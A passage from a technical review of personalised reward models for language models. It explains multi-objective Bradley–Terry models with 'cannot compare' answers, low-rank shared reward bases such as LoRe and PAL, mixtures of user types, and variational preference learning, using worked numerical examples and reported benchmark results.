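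The proof holds the network fixed, so it would work equally well for two outputs fitted separately to the same features. It therefore explains why the outputs tend to agree but not why joint training improves them. The team proves in a second theorem that, with enough data, joint training reduces the error of both outputs, because ratings and choices each provide information about the shared network. This theorem again assumes that overall preference and attribute quality are positively correlated.

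That assumption is reasonable for an average over many people but can fail for one person. Suppose the multiples in the proof are 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity. Their average is 0.4, so the theorem applies. A user who only wants brevity puts a weight of −1 on verbosity, which makes the relevant multiple −0.2. Responses with higher overall scores then tend to be worse for that user.

### New prompts, not new users

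The paper describes its main tests as "out-of-distribution", which in the best-of-N and reinforcement-learning tests refers to new prompts, not new users. These tests involve no users, and one gold model scores every response by the same standard, so they include no differences in preferences.

The researchers also tested SMORM's overall score on two other benchmarks, after training it on Unified-Feedback choices and HelpSteer2 ratings. With 400,000 choices, accuracy rose from 73.4% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench. These are good results, since new prompts and responses are hard for a reward model. But the researchers didn't report accuracy by user, so the results don't show whether SMORM predicts a particular unseen user's choices any better.

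### Letting a rater answer "cannot compare"

Attribute models require someone to choose the attributes and collect ratings for each. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to learn several scores from comparisons alone. In each comparison, the rater may prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equal, or say that they can't be compared.

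The last two answers mean different things. Two nearly identical routes to work are equal, but a fast, dangerous route and a slow, safe one may be impossible to compare, because each is much better in one respect. Developers usually discard such answers as mistakes, but Drago and colleagues argue that they show where a person's goals conflict. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people who were allowed to postpone a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

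Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry (MOBT) model assumes that the rater values each option on d separate objectives. Let δ₁ to δ_d be the first option's advantage on each one, D their sum and m their mean. Each answer gets a score:

- first option better: D/2
- second option better: −D/2
- equal: α
- cannot compare: γ · √[(δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²] + β

The square root measures how unevenly the advantage is spread over the objectives. It is zero when the first option is ahead by the same amount on all of them, and large when that option is far ahead on some and far behind on others. The parameters α and β set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the rater is to conflict.

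A softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all four so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This example has two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first option is ahead by 2 on both, D is 4 and the spread is zero, so the scores are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 0.14, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.17, so the probability that the first option is preferred is 7.39/10.17, or about 73%. If the first option is ahead by 3 on one objective and behind by 3 on the other, D is zero and the spread is √18, or about 4.24. The exponential for "cannot compare" is then about 69.6 out of a total of 73.2, so the probability of that outcome is about 95%.

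| Advantage of the first option | First | Second | Equal | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 72.6% | 1.3% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| (3, −3) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 0) | 30.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 56.8% |

A scalar Bradley–Terry model that received only the sum would give each option 50% in both the second and third rows, so it couldn't distinguish a severe conflict from two identical options. The MOBT model's most likely answer is "cannot compare" for the conflict and "equal" for the identical options.

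When the rater picks a side, the two models give the same probabilities. In the first row, the first option's share of the clear choices is 72.6/(72.6 + 1.3), or 98%, which is also what the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a difference of 4. With one objective and no "cannot compare" answers, MOBT becomes a model of ties that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. Without "equal" answers either, it becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

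The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. The first option is better on one objective and no worse on the other, so a rater has no reason to hesitate, yet "cannot compare" is the most likely answer. This happens because the formula measures how much the advantages differ in size but does not account for whether any of them is negative. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show that γ must be below about 0.71 to make a clear preference more likely than "cannot compare" whenever one option is better on one objective and no worse on the other. With γ at 0.5, the probabilities in the last row are 48% for the first option and 31% for "cannot compare".

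With three or more objectives, γ has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Below the lower limit, the model won't reliably give "cannot compare" when objectives conflict. For three objectives, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61. For four or more, no value of γ satisfies both limits.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a training algorithm that keeps going downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of their four answers can have a convex loss if it also meets some basic requirements. When the options don't differ on any objective, the most likely answer must be "equal". When one option is far ahead on every objective, the most likely answer must be that it is better. When each option is far ahead on at least one objective, the most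 likely answer must be "cannot compare".

In the MOBT example, the loss is not convex. Suppose the rater answered "cannot compare". The loss is 0.05 when the advantages are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 1.54 at the midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. We can infer from the answer that the objectives conflict, but not which option is better on which objective. Averaging the two possible explanations gives (0, 0), where there is no conflict.

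The general proof supposes that all four losses are convex and follows the line from one extreme conflict, through zero, to the opposite one:

1. "Cannot compare" must be the likeliest of four answers at both extremes, so its probability there is above one quarter and its loss is finite. A convex function that approaches a finite value in both directions must be constant. The probability of "cannot compare" is therefore the same everywhere on the line. Call it p.
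2. At zero, "equal" must be likelier than "cannot compare", so its probability is above p, and p must be below one half.
3. If the probability of "equal" approached anything above zero at an extreme, convexity would prevent it from falling on the way there. It would still be above p at the extreme, where "cannot compare" is supposed to win. So it must approach zero.
4. At each extreme, the two clear preferences then share the remaining 1 − p. Each must be below p, so each is above 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the argument in step 1, they are constant too.
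5. With the other three probabilities constant, "equal" must also be constant. It approaches zero at the extremes, so it is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

In practice, training may not find the best solution. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error for options described by a fixed list of features. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The rest does not shrink and is proportional to how often the rater answers "cannot compare", so it is largest for the conflicts the model was built to capture. For two objectives, they have a method that avoids this by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient method for three or more remains an open problem.

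Training a language-model reward model is non-convex anyway if developers retrain the whole network. The result matters more for developers who fit only a last layer to fixed features, because ordinary Bradley–Terry training is convex and reliable in that case.

### What the comparisons can identify

Even with unlimited answers from the rater, the data don't fully determine the objectives. Two different sets of values can produce the same four probabilities for every pair, much as adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

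The comparisons identify the sum of the objectives up to the usual additive constant, but not the scale of the conflict, because doubling every deviation from the mean and halving γ leaves each score unchanged. The developer therefore has to fix γ in advance.

With two objectives and γ known, the only ambiguity is which objective is which. We can't tell from the answers whether (3, −3) means faster but less safe or safer but less fast. With three or more objectives, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Advantages of (2, 0, −2) have the same sum and the same spread as (1.15, 1.15, −2.31), so they produce the same probabilities. More generally, rotating one set of objectives into another can leave every prediction unchanged. The learned objectives are then mixtures with no natural names, unlike the attributes in SMORM.

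This limits what a developer could do for a user with unusual priorities. The developer can always recover the behaviour that is best when all objectives count equally, because it depends only on their sum. But suppose there are two objectives, the rater's true γ is 0.5, and the developer fixes it at 1. Putting all the weight on one learned objective then means putting 75% on one true objective and 25% on the other, so the developer could not serve a user who cared about only one of them. With three objectives, the guarantees are only approximate for priorities far from equal, and with more than three they become vacuous.

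The theory also assumes that the number of objectives is known. Drago and colleagues consider this realistic when an engineer knows the criteria, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The assumption is harder to defend for chatbot responses, where one person may care about accuracy, tone, length and many other things. A developer could try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts held-out answers, but finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general.

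The identification result also requires the comparisons to include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between options, where k is the number of features. That is 325 for 25 features, but about 8.4 million if the features are the 4,096 numbers in a typical reward model's internal state.

### One simulated expert in a grid

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. The agent's objectives are to reach a target in one corner and spend time in the top row, and a third version adds the objective of avoiding obstacles. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths, with its preferences generated by the MOBT model itself. They fixed γ at its true value and repeated the experiment ten times.

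With two objectives, the model recovered the target objective almost exactly and the general pattern of the top-row objective. With three, it assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two objectives, as the theory predicts. These results confirm the mathematics under ideal conditions, since the expert followed the model's formula exactly. The experiment had no human raters, no language and no second expert, so it didn't test transfer between users.

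The formula describes conflict within one person, and disagreement between people produces different data. Suppose half of all raters firmly prefer the first option and the other half firmly prefer the second. Nobody answers "equal" or "cannot compare", and the pooled answers split evenly between the two options. MOBT can't reproduce this pattern, because equal shares for the two options require D to be zero, and with α above zero, as the theory requires, "equal" is then more likely than either option. A model of both groups would need separate values for each group, or shared objectives with weights that differ between users.

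## Shared scoring functions with weights for each user

People who disagree about a response often care about the same few qualities and differ in how much each one matters to them. A reward model can use this by learning a small set of scoring functions from everyone's choices and giving each user separate weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

The functions φ₁ to φ_K are the reward basis, which all users share, and w₁ to w_K are the weights of user u. Training finds the functions without anyone choosing or naming them in advance, just as it finds the features of an ordinary reward model.

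In the earlier example, one answer is long and fully correct, and the other is short and slightly less accurate. Suppose φ₁ happens to measure correctness and φ₂ verbosity. Ana cares only about correctness, so her weights are (1, 0). Ben cares about correctness too but dislikes long answers, so his are (1, −1).

| Answer | φ₁ | φ₂ | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
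| Short | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ana's score for the long answer is 1 point higher than her score for the short one, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she picks the long answer 73% of the time. Ben's score for the long answer is 1 point lower, so the formula predicts that he picks it 27% of the time. A scalar model trained on equal numbers of their choices would give both answers the same score.

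If all users had the same weights, the sum would be a single function, so this model includes the scalar reward model as a special case. However, according to Barreto and colleagues' theory, the extra freedom means that a model with user weights may need more data than a scalar model to reach the same accuracy when users agree.

### From ranking films to scoring text

A similar problem arose in recommender systems before it arose in language models. For example, a table of how much each of 1,000 people values each of 10,000 films has ten million entries, but each person has compared only a few films.

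Collaborative ranking fills in the gaps by assuming that the table is low-rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of a few shared rows. With five shared rows, there are 55,000 numbers to estimate (5,000 weights and 50,000 shared scores) instead of ten million. *Preference Completion* (2015) fitted such a table to pairwise comparisons by many users.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, adapted the idea to language models. Films form a fixed list, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000²⁰⁴⁸ different texts of 2,048 tokens, far too many for a table with a column for each. *LoRe* therefore replaced the shared rows with a network that computes K scores from the text. In the experiments, this network was an existing reward model, kept frozen, plus a new linear layer with several outputs instead of one.

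Barreto and colleagues proposed nearly the same model at about the same time and called it a reward-feature model. A third group independently developed it and called it PReF.

### Learning the functions, then the person

Training requires a label that shows which choices came from the same rater, though an arbitrary number will do and nobody needs the rater's name. The loss for one choice is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with that rater's weights:

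loss = −log σ(w_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)])

Each choice adjusts the shared functions and the weights of the user who made it, but not other users' weights. Bose and colleagues average the loss over each user's choices before summing across users, so someone with ten choices counts as much as someone with a thousand. Eldagla and colleagues, whose method builds on LoRe, pool all the choices, which gives users who made more choices more influence over the shared functions.

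A model with too few scoring functions can't represent how raters differ. Barreto and colleagues warn that adding too many can turn it into a separate reward model for each rater, with functions that are of little use for anyone else.

When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the weights. For each choice, the frozen network computes the difference between the two responses' scores on each of the K functions. The developer then uses logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the user's choices from these differences.

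Suppose a new user starts with Ana's weights, (1, 0), and then chooses the short answer. The differences, chosen minus rejected, are −1 for correctness and −2 for verbosity, so the model gave this choice a probability of 27%. A training step moves the weights in the direction of the differences, in proportion to the 73% probability the model gave the other answer. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.63, −0.73), and the probability of the user's choice rises to 70%. The step also lowers the weight on correctness, because we can't tell from a single choice which of the two differences mattered to the user.

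Fitting the weights with the scoring functions fixed is a convex problem, but learning both together is not. Suppose there is one function. A weight of 1 and a score difference of 2 give the same weighted difference as a weight of −1 and a score difference of −2, so the loss is 0.13 in both cases. Halfway between these solutions, the weight and the score difference are both zero, and the loss rises to 0.69.

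Fitting weights to only a few choices can give poor weights even though the loss is convex. With 32 functions and ten choices, some set of weights will almost always reproduce all ten choices, and doubling those weights lowers the loss further. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights, so the result depends on when training stops or how heavily the developer penalises large weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also criticises existing methods for fitting each user in isolation and producing a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty, which makes an estimate from five choices look as definite as one from five hundred.

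Barreto and colleagues also favour the linear form because developers can add hand-written functions to the basis, such as one for factual accuracy, and because a new user's weights could go straight into existing methods that produce a chatbot for any weighted mixture of objectives. They acknowledge that such simple adaptation puts more of the burden on training, which has to find functions that suit people it has no data about.

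### Users as points among prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. In this model, each user and each response has a position in a space, and a user tends to prefer whichever response is closer to them. Someone who likes medium-length answers, for example, will reject answers that are too long or too short.

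In the version called PAL-A, a user's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points that the model learns from everyone's choices. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A shared network maps responses and ideal points into the space where the model measures distance.

PAL-A is closely related to the linear model. If z is the position of a response and p is the user's position, the negative squared distance is

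−|z − p|² = −|z|² + 2z · p − |p|²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. The first term is a score that all users share. If the map into the space is linear, the user's position p is a weighted average of the mapped prototypes, so the middle term is a weighted sum of K shared functions. The equivalence no longer holds when a neural network does the mapping, because p is then not such an average.

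PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt. The model turns the response into a list of numbers f(y), and each prototype turns the prompt into another list, g_k(x). The score is

f(y) · [w₁g₁(x) + … + w_Kg_K(x)] = w₁[f(y) · g₁(x)] + … + w_K[f(y) · g_K(x)]

Each bracketed term on the right is a scoring function shared by all users, so PAL-B is a special case of the linear model, as Bose and colleagues point out.

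| Method | What describes a user | Limits on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Weights on shared functions | None |
| LoRe | Weights on shared functions | Non-negative, adding up to 1 |
| PAL-A | A point among prototype points | Non-negative, adding up to 1 |
| PAL-B | A mixture of prototypes that depends on the prompt | Non-negative, adding up to 1 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues) | Weights shared by everyone plus a personal deviation | None |

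Chen and colleagues proved that, for a linear version of PAL-A, the number of choices needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes rather than with D, the number of values that describe a response. This is the main statistical argument for sharing structure between users. But the guarantee requires at least on the order of D² seen users. A typical reward model's internal state has 4,096 values, so D² is about 17 million. Far fewer users may be enough, but their simulations don't establish this, because they used 250 users and a D of at most 16. In those simulations, 40 choices from a new user gave about the same accuracy as for seen users.

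### A user who dislikes what others like

If the weights can't be negative, the model can't represent Ben's preference for the short answer using only correctness and verbosity. The long answer scores 1 point higher on correctness and 2 points higher on verbosity, so any weighted average of the two scores is higher for the long answer. The model needs another scoring function that gives short answers higher scores.

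If there is only one scoring function and the weights must add up to 1, every user has a weight of 1, so LoRe becomes a scalar reward model. With signed weights, a user who dislikes what the function rewards can have a negative weight.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on their 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes:

| Number of functions | LoRe | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 89.0% |
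| 2 | 88.8% | – |

LoRe did no better than chance with one function but caught up when it had two. This is expected, because positive weights on a function and its negative can produce the same rankings as signed weights on the function alone.

These users were an especially hard case for LoRe. In the same population, a separate rule for each user reached 91%, and one function with signed weights came within about two points of that. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between people who liked a particular mixture of qualities and people who disliked it.

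The restriction matters less as the number of functions grows. Signed weights on K functions can describe any point in a K-dimensional space, and K + 1 points can be chosen to enclose any bounded region of that space. LoRe therefore needs only one extra function to represent the same seen users, if training finds suitable functions. For example, three functions would be enough for Ana and Ben.

The region learned in training only has to contain the seen users, so a new user with more extreme tastes may fall outside it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't represent such people, and suggest that future versions could learn new prototypes as users arrive. Signed weights have no such boundary, but a boundary may help when a user has made only a few choices, because it stops the estimate from going far beyond anything seen in training.

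Real users may rarely need a negative weight, which reverses a scoring function. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single function with signed weights to 200 Community Alignment users five times, and only 13 of the 1,000 fitted weights were negative.

### Why a single function has no fixed meaning

Many different sets of learned functions make exactly the same predictions, as with the objectives in Drago and colleagues' model. This makes it hard to justify naming each function and reading a user's weights as a profile of that person. Barreto and colleagues do suggest that each function can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and they list ease of interpretation among their model's advantages.

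In the example, we could replace correctness and verbosity with their sum, ψ₁ = φ₁ + φ₂, and their difference, ψ₂ = φ₁ − φ₂. The long answer then scores 7 and 1, and the short answer scores 4 and 2.

| User | Weights on φ₁ and φ₂ | Weights on ψ₁ and ψ₂ | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The scores are the same as before, but the profiles have changed. Ana seems to care about one quality and Ben about two under the original functions, while under the new ones Ana seems to care about two and Ben about one. Collecting more choices would not reveal which description is right, because both predict every choice equally well.

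The same holds for any number of functions. Eldagla and colleagues write the functions as the columns of a matrix V, so that a user's scoring rule is Vw. For any invertible matrix R,

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

Replacing V with VR and every user's w with R⁻¹w therefore leaves all predictions unchanged. The data can determine each user's overall scoring rule, up to the usual constants, and the range of rules the functions can produce together, but not the individual functions. A developer could choose R to make one function resemble almost any named quality within that range.

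Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the shared rule and each user's complete rule. When they need separate axes, they apply a fixed statistical procedure to the differences between users. This makes the axes reproducible, but they are determined by the procedure rather than by the users' choices.

Requiring non-negative weights that add up to 1 reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. With three scoring functions, each user is a point in a triangle whose corners are the functions. Any larger triangle around it also contains every user, so its corners are a different set of functions that fits equally well. Adding a hand-written function for accuracy fixes what that function measures, but its weight may not fully reflect how much a user cares about accuracy. If a learned function also partly measures accuracy, some of that concern can show up in the learned function's weight.

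Even complete rules can be hard to recover. In the test on simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues found that for about half of the users, the learned rule was at least as close to another user's true rule as to their own. A model can thus predict choices well while confusing people with similar tastes. This matters little when ranking responses but a lot when claiming to know what someone values.

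### Ten choices from 500 simulated users

The main test of the reward-feature model used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs. Barreto and colleagues replaced the dataset's ratings with the preferences of their simulated users, who judge 13 properties of the text. Ten describe the response alone: its length, the average length of its sentences and words, and the shares of vowels, punctuation, alliteration, adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns. The other three measure how many of the response's words repeat, are synonyms of, or are antonyms of words in the prompt.

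There are 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. For each response, a user adds up the values of the properties they like, subtracts the values of those they dislike, and always picks the response with the higher total. In the main experiment, each user had a 70% chance of liking any given property.

The researchers trained a Gemma language model to learn 32 scoring functions from the choices of 60 raters, without giving it the 13 properties. They then fitted weights for each of 500 new users.

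| Choices from each new user | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 ± 2.2% |
| 3 | 57.5 ± 1.1% |
| 5 | 58.9 ± 0.6% |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 1.8% |
| 30 | 76.6 ± 7.9% |
| 50 | 77.7 ± 3.3% |
| 90 | 79.0 ± 1.7% |

The margins are 99% confidence intervals. With ten choices, the personalised model beat the scalar model's 62.6%, but with five or fewer it did worse than a model that ignored the user. The jump of almost 12 points between five and ten choices doesn't fit the rest of the results, and the researchers don't explain it.

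Having more raters improved the results, and so did having enough scoring functions. With at least 32 functions, accuracy hardly fell when the researchers made the users disagree more, whereas the scalar model got much worse. The users' tastes had only 13 dimensions, so the model seems to have needed more functions than dimensions to capture them.

A more flexible alternative was less accurate than the scalar model. The researchers froze Gemma and trained a small neural network on top of it together with the users' weights. With ten choices per user, accuracy was 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. They suspected that the network had too many parameters for so little data, but even 100 choices per user raised accuracy only to 57.1% and 56.2%.

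The team also compared their model with variational preference learning, which uses a network to turn a user's choices into a description of that user. The two methods were practically tied, at 61.6% and 61.5%, though the test protocols differed slightly. The comparison covered only four simulated users, all of whom had been in the training data.

### Large language models given the same choices

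Another way to personalise a judgment is to put a user's earlier choices in a language model's prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. They gave each model ten choices by a simulated user and asked it to predict another of that user's choices. Both models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers suggest that the models fell back on their own judgment instead of using the examples, and that this judgment had little to do with properties such as the share of vowels. To check, they created a user who always picked the response that UltraFeedback's ratings called more helpful. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten. GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten examples. The models could therefore predict a more conventional taste, and examples made no noticeable difference.

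This is weak evidence against prompting in general. The models were instructed to "act as an impartial judge" and be as objective as possible. The earlier choices were presented as help in understanding the task, with no mention that they came from one person whose tastes the model should imitate. In the helpfulness test, a model's ordinary judgment was already a reasonable guide, so examples could add less. Newer models with clearer instructions might do much better, at least for tastes that people can put into words.

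### PAL's result on unseen users

Chen and colleagues reported a much larger gain for unseen users. They used a version of the Reddit TL;DR summaries and compared PAL with DPO and P-DPO, a personalised form of DPO. They retrained the underlying 350-million-parameter language model in the larger PAL models and kept it frozen in the smaller ones. All PAL models had two prototypes and received ten choices from each unseen user.

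| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, small | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A, large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Only the large version of PAL-B achieved the headline gain of 36 points. The large version of PAL-A did almost as well on seen users but lost about 17 points on unseen ones, and the small version was at chance for both. The paper's theorems concern a form of PAL-A, so they don't explain the best result.

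The unseen users were also much simpler than real people. The researchers took 31 TL;DR raters, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and replaced their actual choices to match. The seen users followed a similar rule. One choice is therefore enough to identify a user's group. Going from 10 choices to 100 raised the best model's accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.0%, so the remaining errors probably came from estimating length rather than from identifying the user's group.

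The comparison also favours PAL, since P-DPO treats all unseen users alike and doesn't use their ten choices. Both baselines did worse than always picking the longer summary, a rule that involves no personalisation and would be right for 70% of the unseen users. The experiment shows that PAL-B can quickly place a new user in one of two known groups, but it gives little evidence about users whose tastes differ in more complicated ways.

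The team didn't use personalisation on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real people's choices between AI-generated pictures. They used one prototype, which gives every user the same scoring rule, because they thought the dataset's strict instructions to raters had removed much of the disagreement. PAL-B reached 70.5% there, against 68.0% for a leading image reward model. To test personalisation, the researchers added colour filters to the pictures and simulated one group that liked red tones and another that liked blue. PAL-B then reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for a model with one score for everyone.

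### Users built to fit the model

Most of these tests used simulated users whose tastes already had the structure that the methods assume:

| Test | How the simulated users chose |
|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, main test | A sum of 13 text properties, each with a weight of 1 or −1 |
| LoRe on PersonalLLM | A weighted sum of ten reward models |
| Signed weights against LoRe | A weighted sum of directions in the reward model's internal state |
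| PAL on TL;DR | Longer or shorter summary, depending on the group |

The match is closest for LoRe because its PersonalLLM users have non-negative weights that add up to 1, as LoRe requires. Ten functions that matched the ten reward models would therefore predict every choice. Bose and colleagues also had each user choose between the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight replies, which makes the preferences unusually clear.

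Such tests can check whether a method finds structure that is known to be there, but not whether real people have that structure. A real user might want brevity only when in a hurry, value humour until it becomes tiresome, or apply different standards to medical and legal questions. A linear model can represent such tastes only if its shared functions already include the relevant combinations of prompt and response, and users constructed as weighted sums don't test whether they do. Bose and colleagues also used real people's choices, but a later re-test traced LoRe's high published accuracy to a data-formatting error.

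In a less circular experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. In each round, one model served as the unseen user and the others as the raters. The researchers did not construct the unseen user as a weighted sum of the others, so the shared functions could have failed to describe it. The personalised model still matched or beat competing methods in most cases.

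To get enough disagreement, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The results therefore apply to contested pairs, and the gain across all pairs would probably be smaller. The successes are more impressive because each round had only seven or nine raters from which to learn the functions.

Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages over many raters and so hides some of their differences. That is plausible, but individuals are also less consistent than reward models, which give the same answer every time. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights on Community Alignment and found no gain, even for the 37 users with at least 250 choices each.

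## Learning a new user from a few choices

A model with shared scoring functions has to estimate a new user's weights from a handful of choices. Many sets of weights will usually fit those choices equally well.

Suppose a new user, Cleo, has made three choices, and the shared functions measure correctness and verbosity. In the earlier example, Ana cared only about correctness, with weights (1, 0), and Ben also disliked long answers, with weights (1, −1). The first three rows of the table show how the response Cleo chose differed from the one she rejected. The last row shows how the long answer from the earlier example differed from the short one. Each percentage is the probability of choosing the first response in that comparison.

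| Comparison | Correctness | Verbosity | With Ana's weights | With Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo's first choice | +2 | +1 | 88% | 73% |
| Cleo's second choice | +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Cleo's third choice | +1 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| Long answer against short | +1 | +2 | 73% | 27% |

Both sets of weights give Cleo's three choices a combined probability of 47%, so the choices are no evidence for one set over the other. But the two sets make opposite predictions about whether she would pick the long answer. If her weight on correctness is 1, any weight on verbosity between −2 and 1 ranks all three of her pairs correctly. Fifty more choices like the second one still wouldn't show how she feels about length.

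A developer can fill the gap with what is known about other users, or ask Cleo a more informative question.

### Sorting users into types

The simplest way to use other people's choices is to assume that every user belongs to one of K types. Each type has its own scoring function r_k and makes up a share p_k of all users. The result is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = p₁σ(r₁(y₁) − r₁(y₂)) + … + p_Kσ(r_K(y₁) − r_K(y₂))

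For a new user, the shares serve as starting probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates them after each choice:

new p_k = p_kP_k / (p₁P₁ + … + p_KP_K)

Here P_k is the probability that someone of type k would make that choice. If half of all users are like Ana and half are like Ben, Cleo's first three choices leave the probabilities at 50% each. If she then picks the short answer over the long one, the probability that she is like Ben rises to 73%. After three such choices it is 95%.

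Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learned a mixture with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the user types behind the choices and refitting each type's scoring function. In one experiment, most users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A chatbot trained with a single score wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness, which showed why small groups need a mixture. The team then trained one chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, rather than to predict what a new individual would choose.

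Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that a single score's loss has a lower bound, which rises as the choices of different user types diverge. With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, the best a single score can do is predict a 50% chance that a user picks the long answer over the short one, for an average loss of 0.69. Knowing each user's type lowers the loss to 0.58. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.107 here, and the actual gap is 0.111.

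In MiCRo, the shares depend on the prompt. The team put several scoring functions on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and trained a small network, called a router, to turn each prompt into a set of shares. They then added text to the prompts describing what the user wanted, and trained the router further on 50 labelled examples per attribute. For each example, the update is

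new p_k ∝ p_k · exp(−loss_k / τ)

where loss_k is −log P_k. With τ at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a larger τ makes the shares change more slowly. The router learns to produce the updated shares from the text alone, so it needs no choices from a new user, only a description of what that user wants.

Shen and colleagues trained a version on HelpSteer2 and tested it on a dataset with nine other criteria, including scientific rigour and humour. It was 81.3% accurate, against 77.5% for a single-score model. With a much larger training collection, the margin shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%). The test involved new criteria rather than new users, although they describe it as a test on unseen users, and the added text specified which criterion applied.

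A mixture works badly for people who don't belong to any of its types. Someone who dislikes length half as much as Ben matches neither Ana's type nor Ben's. As that person makes more choices, Bayes' rule will usually still concentrate the probability on whichever type fits slightly better, even though both are wrong.

### Turning choices into a vector

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the types with a continuous space. One network, the encoder, reads a user's choices and returns a bell curve for each dimension of the space, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The model draws a vector z from these curves. A second network, the decoder, then scores responses with z as an extra input. The training loss is

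loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) + β · KL

For each dimension, the KL penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero when μ is 0 and s is 1. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* reported improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods.

The penalty can also lead the model to stop distinguishing between users. Because the decoder can often predict choices fairly well from the prompt and responses alone, training can settle on a solution where the encoder returns the same standard bell curve for everyone, which makes the penalty zero. The decoder then ignores z, and the model becomes a scalar reward model.

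Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens in practice. The problem, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models of this kind. To detect it, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's choices and gave the result to the encoder. A working encoder should describe this opposite user very differently. On a toy dataset about pets, the encoder of a 3-billion-parameter model returned means with the opposite sign for the opposite user, but the encoder of an 8-billion-parameter model returned the same output for both users.

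Their harder tests used simulated users, each of whom followed one of GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, such as honesty or helpfulness. The model saw up to eight choices from each user. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Single score | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Four types of user | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, only two to four choices each | 56.9% | 56.9% | 58.1% |

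With four types and up to eight choices, no dimension of VPL's vector varied noticeably between users. With two types, 88% of the dimensions varied, but VPL was still no more accurate than a single score. A vector can therefore differ between users without helping to predict their choices.

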